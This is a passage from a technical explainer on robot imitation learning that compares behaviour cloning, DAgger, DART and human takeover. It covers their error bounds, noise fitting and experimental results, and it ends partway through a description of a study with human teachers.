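# Human takeover, DAgger and DART in robot imitation learning: data efficiency, user burden and safety

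## Why imitation drifts, and three ways to collect corrections

Imitation learning trains a robot from examples of a person doing the task, rather than from hand-written rules or trial and error against a reward. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces the field to driving experiments that Dean Pomerleau published in 1989. Pomerleau drove a vehicle, recorded coarse camera images and steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the steering angle for a new image. Much the same method now trains robot arms to load dish racks and sort Lego bricks.

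Pomerleau also ran into the recipe's main weakness. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the car would steer towards the edge of the road and could not get back. A person who drives well stays in the middle, so the recordings contain few examples of returning from the edge.

Three techniques collect the missing examples from a person. In DAgger, the person reviews the states the robot reaches and labels each one with the action it should have taken. DART adds noise to the person's demonstrations as they perform them, so the demonstrations include recoveries. In human takeover, the person watches the robot work and takes the controls when it goes wrong.

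### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

Take a robot arm that has to pick up a mug and hang it on a rack. A state is the situation at one instant: the angles of the joints, the position of the mug, the position of the peg. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. One attempt at the task from start to finish is a rollout. When a person drives the arm through the task by remote control and the robot records each state with the action the person chose, the result is a demonstration, and the person is the human teacher. (Papers also write expert, supervisor or operator.)

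In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including hanging a mug on a rack. Their policies use three camera images and the robot's joint positions to produce target joint positions, which the robot executes at 30 steps per second.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get such a policy. The engineer pools the demonstrations into pairs of observations and actions, then fits a model that reproduces the action from the observation. This is ordinary supervised learning. The robot never tries the task during training, and the teacher never comments on an attempt. The method scales well. Allshire and colleagues published a dataset of 134,806 recorded episodes of 195 tasks, totalling 3,553 hours.

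Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and that a prediction has no effect on the next example. These assumptions are reasonable for sorting photographs but fail for a robot, whose actions change both its surroundings and its next observation. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) is organised around this loop. If the gripper closes too low on a mug's handle, the next camera image shows the mug at an angle that no demonstration contains.

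Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the robot reaches when it acts. Laskey and colleagues give it a size. Let the loss of a policy be its total disagreement with the teacher's choices, summed over a rollout. Then:

loss on the robot's rollouts = loss on the teacher's rollouts + (loss on the robot's rollouts − loss on the teacher's rollouts)

The difference in brackets is the extra loss caused by covariate shift. Behaviour cloning reduces the loss on the teacher's rollouts but does not directly reduce this difference.

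### How one small error grows

Suppose the policy for the mug matches the human teacher's action in 99 of every 100 recorded states. When the arm runs without the teacher, it reaches for the handle but closes the gripper a few millimetres too low. A person who made this minor error would shift the grip and carry on.

The mug now hangs at a tilt. The camera image is unlike those in the demonstrations, where the teacher always gripped the handle squarely. The policy still outputs an action, but no training example shows what that action should be. The 1% error rate applies only to the teacher's states, and the rate here is probably higher. Suppose the arm carries the mug towards the peg along the usual path, as if the mug were upright.

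The handle misses the peg and the rim hits it. The mug is now wedged against the peg, which is even further from anything in the data, because no teacher let a demonstration go that wrong. But the arm's joints are close to where they were at the end of each demonstration, when the teacher opened the gripper, so the policy opens the gripper and the mug falls.

This sequence can occur even when the policy is well trained. Bagnell gives the example of a racing game in which a linear model learned to steer from screen images recorded while a person drove. A linear model was adequate for the task, and its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, which rules out overfitting. The car still failed three or four times a lap, even with a very large training set.

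Newer and much larger policies have the same trouble. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) work with vision-language-action models, policies built on pretrained networks that take in images and a written instruction. Most training of these models, they write, still relies on successful demonstrations, and small deviations in grip, contact or the timing between two arms can quickly derail a task. They add that such deviations rarely make the task impossible. A correction would still rescue the rollout, but the training data contain none. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar account for robot hands, where a small error in approach, finger contact or object pose changes the observations that follow.

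### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the growth can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the human teacher, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Give each step of the task a cost between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost when policy π runs for T steps and J(π*) for the teacher's own expected cost. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use, the result is:

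J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The policy can leave the teacher's path at any of T steps, so the chance that it does so at some point is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may go wrong at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, adding a penalty of at most 1 each time. The total penalty after leaving is therefore at most T, and multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

Suppose ε = 0.01, T = 100, and the teacher hangs the mug at zero cost. If mistakes did not affect later steps, a policy with a 1% error rate would make Tε = 1 mistake on average in 100 steps. The bound is T²ε = 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the highest possible cost for a rollout of 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each. So even if the policy agrees with the teacher in 99% of the recorded states, the bound does not rule out a rollout that is wrong at every step.

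The bound is tight. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the cloned policy's cost is exactly (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε, which is 100 for these numbers. This could happen with a policy that always gets the first action wrong but would match the teacher in each of the next 99 states on the teacher's path. Its average error over the teacher's states is 1 in 100, but the robot never reaches those 99 states when it acts on its own.

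Less contrived cases give milder results. If the policy has a 1% chance of error at every step, and every step after the first error has a cost of 1, the expected cost over 100 steps is about 37. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the same error rate leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions. Both figures are far above the single mistake that a 1% error rate suggests.

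The growth with T matters more than any of these figures, because doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound, while halving ε only halves it. To bring the bound down to one bad step in a 100-step task, the policy's error rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000. Even 100 steps is short compared with the average episode in the dataset from Allshire and colleagues, which lasts about 95 seconds, or roughly 2,800 steps at 30 steps per second.

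However, Bagnell advises reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time one mistake can propagate, so putting 2,800 into the formula would be wrong. A crooked grip on a mug may last until the mug is on the rack, while a slight wobble on the way to the handle may disappear within a few steps. The theorem also describes the worst case and does not establish how often real tasks come near it. Recent theoretical work examines when behaviour cloning avoids quadratic growth, and DAgger can reduce the growth to linear if the teacher can recover easily from the policy's errors.

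### Three ways to collect corrections

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind is an inefficient way to fix drift. Allshire and colleagues tried to teach a pretrained policy to fold a cardboard box, and collected ten extra hours of demonstrations under a strict common procedure. After training on them, performance was still only 24%. The policy followed the general course of the task but failed at the small adjustments in between. No one can record every situation in advance because there are far too many possible camera images, and, as Bagnell adds, perhaps no model of the chosen type could fit them all. The robot needs data from the states it is likely to reach.

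Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, describe the usual remedy, which is to train a policy on demonstrations and then let it run while a person corrects its errors. DAgger and human takeover both work this way, but in DART the person keeps demonstrating and the policy never controls the robot during data collection.

| Method | Who controls the robot during collection | Whose states the robot visits | What the human supplies | When the policy is retrained |
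|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The human teacher, throughout | The teacher's | Complete demonstrations | Once, after collection ends |
| DAgger | The current policy; in some versions a coin toss at each step gives control to the teacher or the policy | The policy's, or those of the mixture | An action label for every visited state | After every round, on all data so far |
| DART | The human teacher, with random noise added to the commands | The teacher's, spread wider by the noise | Complete demonstrations, including recoveries from the noise | Between batches of demonstrations, when the noise is also refitted |
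| Human takeover | The policy until the teacher steps in, then the teacher alone until handing back | The policy's up to the takeover, then those along the teacher's recovery | The decision when to step in, and a corrective demonstration | After every round, on all data so far |

An action label is the action the human teacher considers right in a given state, whether or not the robot carries it out. A round is one cycle of running the policy, collecting corrections and retraining. A corrective demonstration is a record of the states and the human's actions during a takeover.

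In the mug example, the mug hangs at a tilt near the rack. In plain DAgger, the policy keeps control. The teacher indicates "rotate the wrist, move left", and the computer stores that answer with the camera image, but the arm continues towards the peg without following it. The robot therefore reaches later, worse states, and the teacher labels those too.

In DART, the teacher controls the robot while small, random noise pushes the gripper off course. The teacher steers it back, so the recording includes both a tilted mug and the motion that straightens it. The noise simulates the policy's errors, so it needs to resemble them. Laskey and colleagues therefore re-estimate the noise from how much the current policy disagrees with the teacher.

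With human takeover, the teacher watches the policy carry the tilted mug, decides that it will miss, takes the controls, straightens the mug and either finishes the job or hands control back. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version in which only the stretch under human control enters the training data. This kind of takeover is human-gated, meaning that the teacher decides when to take control and when to return it. In robot-gated methods, the robot or a monitor attached to it requests help, for example when the policy's uncertainty is high.

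### Two uses of the name DAgger

Ross and colleagues circulated DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2010 and published it in 2011. In their algorithm, the human teacher labels every state that the rollout visits. Some authors still use the name in that sense. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a learner that acts for a whole episode, after which the expert labels the states it visited. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a teacher likewise labels the states that the student policy reaches.

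In much recent work on robot arms, "DAgger" means human takeover. Allshire and colleagues cite the 2011 paper for a procedure in which a person steps in when the policy struggles and completes the task by remote control. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, uses the name for taking over as soon as the policy starts to fail. *DeMaVLA* (2026) has a section on "Human-in-the-Loop DAgger" and describes its advantage as sparing the expert from labeling states continuously, which the original algorithm requires.

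Liufu and colleagues are more careful and call their procedure "DAgger-style rather than canonical DAgger", because their expert supplies a corrective stretch after something has gone wrong and does not relabel each visited state. The guarantee that Ross and colleagues proved assumes labels throughout the rollout, including the steps on which the policy was heading toward failure. A takeover leaves those steps without a label from the teacher, so the proof does not automatically apply.

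From here on, "DAgger" alone means the 2011 algorithm. Variants go by their own names, such as HG-DAgger, the human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues, and *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which mixes the person's commands with the policy's during a correction.

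## How DAgger labels the states the robot reaches

Ross and colleagues describe DAgger in a few lines. As before, π* is the human teacher, and π̂ᵢ is the policy at the start of round i.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In each round i, from 1 to N, form the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At every step a weighted coin toss gives control to the teacher with probability βᵢ and to the policy otherwise.
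3. Run this mixture for one or more rollouts of T steps.
4. Record each state s that the robot visited, whoever was in control, together with the teacher's action label π*(s).
5. Add these pairs to D.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on everything in D.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that scores best on validation data.

The mixing probability β determines how often the teacher, rather than the learned policy, controls the robot. Ross and colleagues typically set β₁ = 1, which makes the first round ordinary demonstration. After that, β can shrink gradually, for example by half each round, or drop straight to zero. A gradual decline can help because early policies make many mistakes and take the robot to states that a better policy would never reach. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds approaches zero. In practice, dropping straight to zero often worked best.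 *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) leaves β out altogether because setting it to zero only improves the original bound.

### From regret to a linear bound

Ross and colleagues analysed DAgger as an online learning problem, in which a learner makes a choice each round and then incurs a loss. The loss can change unpredictably from round to round. Regret is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

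In DAgger, the choice is a policy, and the loss in round i is its disagreement with the teacher on the states visited in that round. Suppose β is zero, so that the policy alone controls the robot. The loss of π̂ᵢ in round i is then its error on the states it reaches itself, which behaviour cloning never measures. Write εₙ for the lowest average loss that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve over all N rounds, and γₙ for the average regret. Then:

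average loss of the policies on their own states ≤ εₙ + γₙ

At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so its loss on its own states is at most εₙ + γₙ. Retraining on all the data so far is a standard online-learning method called Follow-the-Leader. Its regret vanishes if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola.

The remaining step turns disagreement into task cost, and for this Ross and colleagues use the recovery cost u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the human teacher acts from then on. Imagine a rollout in which the policy acts for the first k steps and the teacher for the rest. With k = 0 the cost is the teacher's own, and with k = T it is the policy's. Raising k by one gives the policy one more step, which adds at most u if the policy disagrees with the teacher there and nothing if it agrees. If ε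 is the average rate of disagreement on the policy's own states, adding up all T steps gives:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

For DAgger, εₙ replaces ε, and the full theorem adds a term that does not grow with T. The theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

With the earlier values of ε = 0.01 and T = 100, and a recovery cost u of 1, the main term is uTε = 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. Doubling the task length only doubles the DAgger figure.

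The improvement depends on u. If a wrong action tilts the mug and the teacher needs five costly steps to straighten it, u and the bound are both 5. If the mug falls where the arm cannot reach it, one mistake can ruin the rest of the rollout, so u approaches 100 and the bound is no better than for behaviour cloning.

The two values of ε also measure error on different states. For behaviour cloning, these are the teacher's states. For DAgger, they include whatever states the policies reached, such as those with a mug wedged against the peg, and an error of 1% may be much harder to achieve there. Gao and colleagues similarly note that the bound assumes a low loss is achievable on the visited states and does not guarantee performance with a finite amount of data. Neural networks also break the convexity assumption, so the theorem does not strictly cover most current robot policies, though Lee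 and colleagues note that these methods have often worked well with neural networks.

### The last policy may not be the best

The theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence is good, but engineers often keep the last one, which was trained on the most data. Cheng and Boots (2018) show in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* that the last policy can perform badly in a family of algorithms that includes DAgger.

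Their example has two steps. The policy outputs the same number x at both, and the next state is ten times the first output. The cost is the squared difference between that state and the second output, so x = 0 is perfect. Suppose a small numerical error makes the policy start at x = 1. The next state is 10, the teacher labels it 10, and the retrained policy outputs 10. This produces a state of 100, and the best fit to the labels 10 and 100 is their average, 55. An output of 55 produces a state of 550, and the average of the three labels is 220. The cost has then risen from 81 to about 3.9 million, although each retrained policy was the best fit to all the labels collected before it.

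If the multiplier is below 1 instead of 10, the sequence shrinks towards zero. More generally, Cheng and Boots prove that the last policy converges if the visited states are not too sensitive to changes in the policy. If they are too sensitive, adding an extra penalty to the training loss, called regularisation, can restore stability.

Lee and colleagues describe a related problem with low regret, which means that the policies do about as well as one fixed policy that performs well on average across all the states seen in training. For a car, most of those states may be easy lane-following, so a car with low regret can still be bad at avoiding collisions. They prefer dynamic regret, which compares each policy with the best possible one for the states of its own round. Dynamic regret is harder to keep low, and no algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret in general. For DAgger, they prove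 that it falls when the visited states change smoothly and slowly enough as the policy changes.

### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games, only one of which had a human teacher. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct joystick position for each image while a linear policy learned to steer. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. As in Bagnell's racing example, recording more laps did not help behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

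In Super Mario Bros., the labels came from a planner that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the result of every move. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do right next to one, and Mario got stuck there. DAgger collected labels in exactly those positions. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 when β was halved each round and 2,980 when it dropped to zero after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner's occasional moves freed Mario, which made the data more varied.

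### Why people label badly without control

A planner can give a correct label without feedback from the controls, but a person usually steers by turning a little, seeing what happens, and then turning a little more.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees, and the pilot had trouble labeling accurately. After the first round, the drone flew itself. The pilot watched its camera feed and moved a joystick that no longer steered it, while a computer recorded the joystick positions as labels. Choosing left or right was easy, but judging how far to turn was hard, and the pilot often turned too far. The pilot also had to react to the drone's unexpected moves, so the labels came late. This got worse as the drone flew faster.

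The researchers added a line to the video that slid left or right with the joystick, showing roughly where the pilot's commands would have taken the drone. They also let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed. After three rounds, the drone got through all 11 indoor obstacle layouts without help. Outdoors, it flew about 50 metres between failures in a sparsely wooded park and about 40 metres in dense forest, where performance dipped slightly after the second round, then improved after the third. With some help, then, a person can supply useful labels without controlling the robot. The pilot could also take over to prevent a crash, so some of the states DAgger is meant to collect never entered the data. DAgger's guarantee still holds in this case if some policy of the chosen type can stay within the safe region.

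Sharing control with the teacher creates a different problem. Kelly and colleagues point out that when β is above zero, control switches back and forth at random. With β = 0.5, the teacher's turn lasts two steps on average, or a fifteenth of a second for an arm that runs at 30 steps per second. The teacher turns the wrist, and the arm follows for an instant and then does something else. This feels like lag in the controls, and people tend to overcorrect for it, which is also how pilots can make an aircraft oscillate.

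A larger β gives the teacher more control and should improve the labels, but at β = 1 DAgger becomes behaviour cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a good compromise always exists. In a driving experiment, they saw instability in DAgger's later rounds. They suspect that perceived lag caused it, but they did not test this separately.

### A comparison with ten human teachers

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested whether these difficulties affect the trained policy. Ten Berkeley students taught a robot to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The arm could rotate its base and extend, and a deep neural network chose both movements from an overhead camera image. An attempt succeeded if at least one object's centre ended up 10 cm or more from the centres of the others.

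The students were familiar with robotics but not with the learning methods. After practising both ways of teaching, each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, which served as the starting data for two policies. The student then gave 40 more demonstrations for one policy and labelled 40 of the robot's own rollouts, in two rounds of 20, for the other. To label a rollout, the student watched it at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done, while an overlay on the video showed the size of the movement. Both policies therefore learned from 60 trajectories, and the order of the two conditions varied between students.

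The researchers tested each policy from 30 new starting positions. Policies trained with DAgger-style labels succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for policies trained only on demonstrations.

Laskey and colleagues had expected this for two reasons. One is that the robot's own rollouts led it to states where it had to back up or change direction sharply, and such corrections are harder to learn. On held-out examples of the kind each policy had trained on, the average error in extending the arm was 3.4 mm for the policy trained on labels and 2.1 mm for the one trained on demonstrations. The average rotation errors were 0.014 and 0.009 radians, respectively. We cannot tell from these errors alone whether the cause was complicated corrections or inconsistent labels.

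The other reason is label quality, which a follow-up test measured more directly. Five of the students each gave five more demonstrations, then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between label and command was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation (the extending movement), so the labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in rotation commands and 5% in translation commands. The students had steered through these states themselves, so the mismatch cannot be due to strange states that only a bad policy would reach.

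This is a small study of one task, with a simple arm and students from one university. The correlations come from only five people. The students demonstrated with a game controller but labelled with a mouse, so the device may explain part of the gap. DAgger had just two rounds of labels, and more rounds might have changed the result. The experiment shows that human labels can be less useful than the same number of demonstrations, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much of the difference comes from poor labels.

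### When DAgger's advantage disappears

Laskey and colleagues also compared the methods in simulation, where the teacher was a program that gave perfect labels. The robot had to cross a grid of 15 × 15 squares to a goal while avoiding penalty squares. Over 100 random grids, DAgger beat behaviour cloning when the policy was a linear classifier, which was too simple to copy the teacher. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the teacher's performance at the same rate. The result was similar when they replaced the label with a random one 30% of the time, although both methods then needed more data.

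A policy expressive enough to represent the teacher's behaviour may therefore need DAgger less. But this evidence comes from a tiny simulated world with plenty of data. The robot also moved in an unintended direction 16% of the time, so even the teacher's demonstrations included recoveries from small errors. A careful person guiding a real arm demonstrates far fewer recoveries.

DAgger can also do worse than behaviour cloning when the policy is simple. In another simulation, a point had to move to a target, and it became four times as heavy if it entered a region beyond the target. The teacher used a different rule for each region but never entered the heavy one. Early DAgger policies overshot into it, which added labels from the second rule to the training data, and a single linear policy could not fit both rules. Behaviour cloning matched the teacher, but DAgger never did.

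Laskey and colleagues then proved that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited, correct labels. In their example, the robot makes three moves, each left or right, and the policy must choose the same direction every time. The teacher first chooses left, but with probability 1/4 the robot slips to the right. The teacher then chooses left twice more if the robot went left, or right twice if it slipped.

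"Always left" is the better policy, with an average of 0.5 disagreements with the teacher per rollout, compared with 1 for "always right". Behaviour cloning eventually learns it because the average demonstration contains 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights, but DAgger may never do so. If the robot happens to slip in more than three quarters of the initial demonstrations, rights outnumber lefts and the first trained policy is "always right". Every rollout of that policy goes down the right branch, where the teacher labels the states left, right, right. Each round adds two rights for every left, so the policy never changes.

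This is consistent with the theorem of Ross and colleagues. "Always right" has low regret because it is the best constant policy for the states on the right branch, but εₙ is large because no constant policy fits those labels well. Laskey and colleagues compare it to a racing car that takes a muddy track instead of the paved road at a fork and then drives well on the mud.

The trap is also unlikely with a few initial demonstrations. Its probability is 25% with one, about 0.4% with four and about 0.04% with ten. A policy that could distinguish the fork from the later states would avoid the trap entirely, because the teacher always labels the fork "left".

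### Correcting each person's bias

Poor labels are less of a problem if each person makes consistent mistakes, because a program can then learn the pattern and correct it. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) proposed a way to do this that improved people's labels by 63% in a pilot study. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues) followed with a larger experiment in a driving simulator.

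The method starts with calibration, in which people watch prepared drives, some successful and some not, and turn a steering wheel to show what the car should be doing. A planner and a controller compute the correct wheel angle at each moment of these drives, and a neural network learns to predict the difference between that angle and the person's label. The network takes in the person's labels from just before to just after that moment, so it can correct for someone who reacts late. It also takes in an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents the person's habits, such as turning too far. For a new person, the program fits only the embedding and leaves the network unchanged.

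Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people. Another 42 people each taught a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles, using behaviour cloning, DAgger and MIND MELD in random order. In the calibration drives, MIND MELD improved this second group's labels by 37.6%. During teaching, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often with MIND MELD as with DAgger, and 2.6 times as often as with behaviour cloning. The advantage over DAgger tended to be larger for people whose labels came later (correlation 0.36), as expected if MIND MELD was correcting their delay.

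Plain DAgger also did better here than in the object-pushing study. The car finished at an average distance of 24.8 from the ball with DAgger, compared with 28.2 with behaviour cloning. Labelling one-dimensional steering with a steering wheel may be easier than marking an arm's movements with a mouse.

Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that most participants were students, that the method assumes a person's habits stay constant, and that they had not tried it on a robot arm. Using it on an arm would require calibration tasks with known correct actions. A program can compute those actions for a car on a simulated course, but the correct joint movements for hanging a mug are harder to obtain.

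Another option is to help the person label better in the first place. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) had the robot tell people what was wrong with their teaching. In a driving simulator, this feedback improved the teaching in two respects and led to better learning on new tasks.

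## How DART adds noise while the human demonstrates

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) avoids the labelling problem by leaving the human teacher at the controls. At each step the teacher gives a command, the computer adds a small random disturbance, and the robot carries out the combined command. The teacher sees the robot drift and steers it back.

The training data pair each state with the teacher's command, without the noise. The noise is only there to move the robot into new states, so the policy should not learn to copy it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) compared training on noisy and clean commands with a simulated running robot. With large noise, policies trained on the noisy commands failed badly, while policies trained on the clean commands improved.

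### Fitting the noise to the policy's errors

The engineer has to decide how strong the noise should be and in which directions it should push. Laskey and colleagues start from their split between ordinary loss and covariate shift, but replace the teacher's undisturbed rollouts with the noisy demonstrations. Training reduces the loss on these demonstrations. The difference between that loss and the loss on the robot's rollouts depends on the noise, and would be zero if the noisy demonstrations visited the same states as the trained robot.

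To limit this difference, Laskey and colleagues use the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Let p be the distribution of the trained robot's rollouts and q the distribution of the noisy demonstrations. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over the robot's rollouts. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if the robot often does things that the noisy teacher would almost never do. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, then:

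size of the difference ≤ T × √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

The proof has two steps. The total loss of a rollout lies between 0 and T, so its averages under p and q differ by at most T times the total variation distance between p and q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality then bounds this distance by √(KL/2).

The best noise by this measure minimises the KL divergence. The probability of a rollout depends on the starting state, the physics and the actions. The first two are the same for the robot and the teacher, so they cancel in the ratio p/q. Only the action probabilities remain, so the best noise makes the noisy teacher as likely as possible to choose the robot's action in each state.

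However, this calculation needs the finished policy, which cannot be trained until the noisy data have been collected. DART uses the current policy instead. It compares the policy's commands with those the teacher already gave in the states of the existing demonstrations, so nobody has to add labels.

For Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, the solution is a simple formula. Let eₜ be the policy's command minus the teacher's command at step t, written as a column of numbers. The fitted covariance matrix is:

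Σ̂ = average over demonstrations of (e₁e₁ᵀ + … + e_T e_Tᵀ) / T

The diagonal of this matrix gives the variance of the noise in each direction. If the policy's errors are mostly sideways, the noise will be mostly sideways too.

The current policy's errors may still be a poor guide to those of the finished policy. DART therefore includes a number α, the engineer's guess at the total squared error that the finished policy will make over a rollout:

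Σ_α = α / (T × tr Σ̂) × Σ̂

The trace, tr Σ̂, is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ̂ and equals the average squared size of the noise at one step. T × tr Σ̂ is therefore the total for a rollout, which the formula rescales to α. This changes the strength of the noise but keeps its shape. The guess for α might come from experience with a similar task.

The full procedure is:

1. Collect a batch of demonstrations with some initial noise, which can be zero.
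2. Train a policy on all the demonstrations so far.
3. Compare its commands with the teacher's on held-out demonstrations and compute Σ̂. (On the training demonstrations, the errors would look too small.)
4. Rescale the noise using α.
5. Collect another batch with the new noise, and repeat from step 2.

### A worked example

Suppose a command has two parts, sideways and vertical movement, and a held-out demonstration has T = 4 steps. The policy's errors are (0.2, 0), (−0.2, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1).

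The squared sideways errors add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.02. The squared vertical errors add up to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so their variance is 0.005. No step has both kinds of error, so the off-diagonal entries of the matrix are zero and Σ̂ = diag(0.02, 0.005). Its trace is 0.025, which adds up to 0.1 over the four steps.

If the engineer expects the finished policy's total squared error to be three times as large, α is 0.3. The scaled covariance is then 3 × Σ̂ = diag(0.06, 0.015). The standard deviation rises from about 0.14 to 0.24 for the sideways noise and from about 0.07 to 0.12 for the vertical noise.

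These errors average out to zero, so Gaussian noise centred on zero suits them. DART is much worse at imitating consistent errors. If the policy's error is (0.2, 0) at every step, squaring removes the sign, so the formula gives a sideways variance of 0.04 and noise that pushes left as often as right. If each command is a small displacement and nobody corrects the errors, the policy drifts 20 units to one side in 100 steps. Noise of the same size, drawn afresh at each step, typically ends up only about 2 units away because most of the pushes cancel.

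### How much the bound guarantees

Laskey and colleagues also prove that Gaussian noise gives a smaller KL divergence than behaviour cloning whenever the policy makes some errors, though this result is weaker than it sounds.

A teacher without noise always takes the same action in a given state, so every other action has probability zero. If the robot ever takes a different action, the ratio p/q has a zero in the denominator and the KL divergence is infinite. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes the divergence finite and therefore smaller than it was without noise. This is all the proof shows, so it holds for noise of any strength, even noise so strong that the teacher cannot do the task. The proof also needs some randomness in the robot's own actions. If the policy always outputs one exact command, the divergence is infinite with Gaussian noise too.

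A task with only two possible actions avoids that complication, so the bound can be calculated. Suppose T = 100 and the policy disagrees with the teacher in 1% of the states it reaches. The best-fitting noise swaps the teacher's action 1% of the time. The KL divergence is then about 5.6, and the bound on the difference is 100 × √2.8, or about 167. The total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so this bound rules nothing out. It would be informative only if the KL divergence were below 2. If the noise swaps half of the teacher's actions, the bound rises to about 589, which is looser but still finite.

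The derivation is a reasonable way to choose noise, but it does not show that DART will outperform behaviour cloning. Laskey and colleagues note that the proof assumes noise does not affect the teacher's choices, which may not be true of people. They also expect no benefit from noise if the policy can represent the teacher perfectly and has enough data.

### Tests with programmed teachers

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated bodies that learn to move forward without falling. The simplest, Hopper, has 3 controls, and the most complex, Humanoid, has 17. The teacher was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner was a network of the same design. To make the task harder, the researchers gave the learner only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration.

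DART matched DAgger's performance on all four bodies, while behaviour cloning fell short on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained the policy after every demonstration and DART retrained it once per batch. Retraining DAgger less often also saved time, but its performance dropped on Walker and Humanoid. During data collection on Humanoid, DART's noise reduced the teacher's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the teacher.

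This comparison gave DART more data in some cases, because a rollout ended when the body fell over. Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, repeated it with equal numbers of labelled examples. The results were similar, but this time DART's noise reduced the teacher's reward by up to 25% on Half-Cheetah. Laskey suggests that the program had too little data early on to estimate the noise well.

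Laskey also replaced the neural network with a linear policy, and DAgger then clearly beat DART on all four bodies. A linear policy is too simple to copy the teacher, so some of its errors remain however many demonstrations it gets. These errors depend on the state and can push the robot the same way again and again, and random noise is a poor match for such errors. DART also centres its noise on the teacher's actions, assuming the trained policy will end up close to them.

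The shape of the noise mattered less than its strength. In one test, Laskey and colleagues drew covariance matrices at random and scaled them to different strengths. With a trace of 0.5, random noise did as well as DART, while much weaker or stronger noise could lead to far higher losses. In the main experiment, noise that was equal in all directions performed badly, and they took this as evidence that the noise needs optimising. But they had set its variance to 1 for every control without tuning it. This gave a trace of 17 on Humanoid, 34 times the strength that worked in the other test, so the bad result is weak evidence about the noise's shape.

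In these tests, therefore, DART's practical advantage was finding a suitable noise strength without a search. An engineer who guessed the strength well could have skipped the fitting.

### Tests with people

A programmed teacher responds to a disturbance instantly and never gets tired or annoyed. To see how people cope with disturbances, Laskey and colleagues asked four people to teach a Toyota home robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Boxes and bottles blocked the way, and the robot had to push them aside, guided by images from its own camera. All four had worked with robots but did not specialise in imitation learning.

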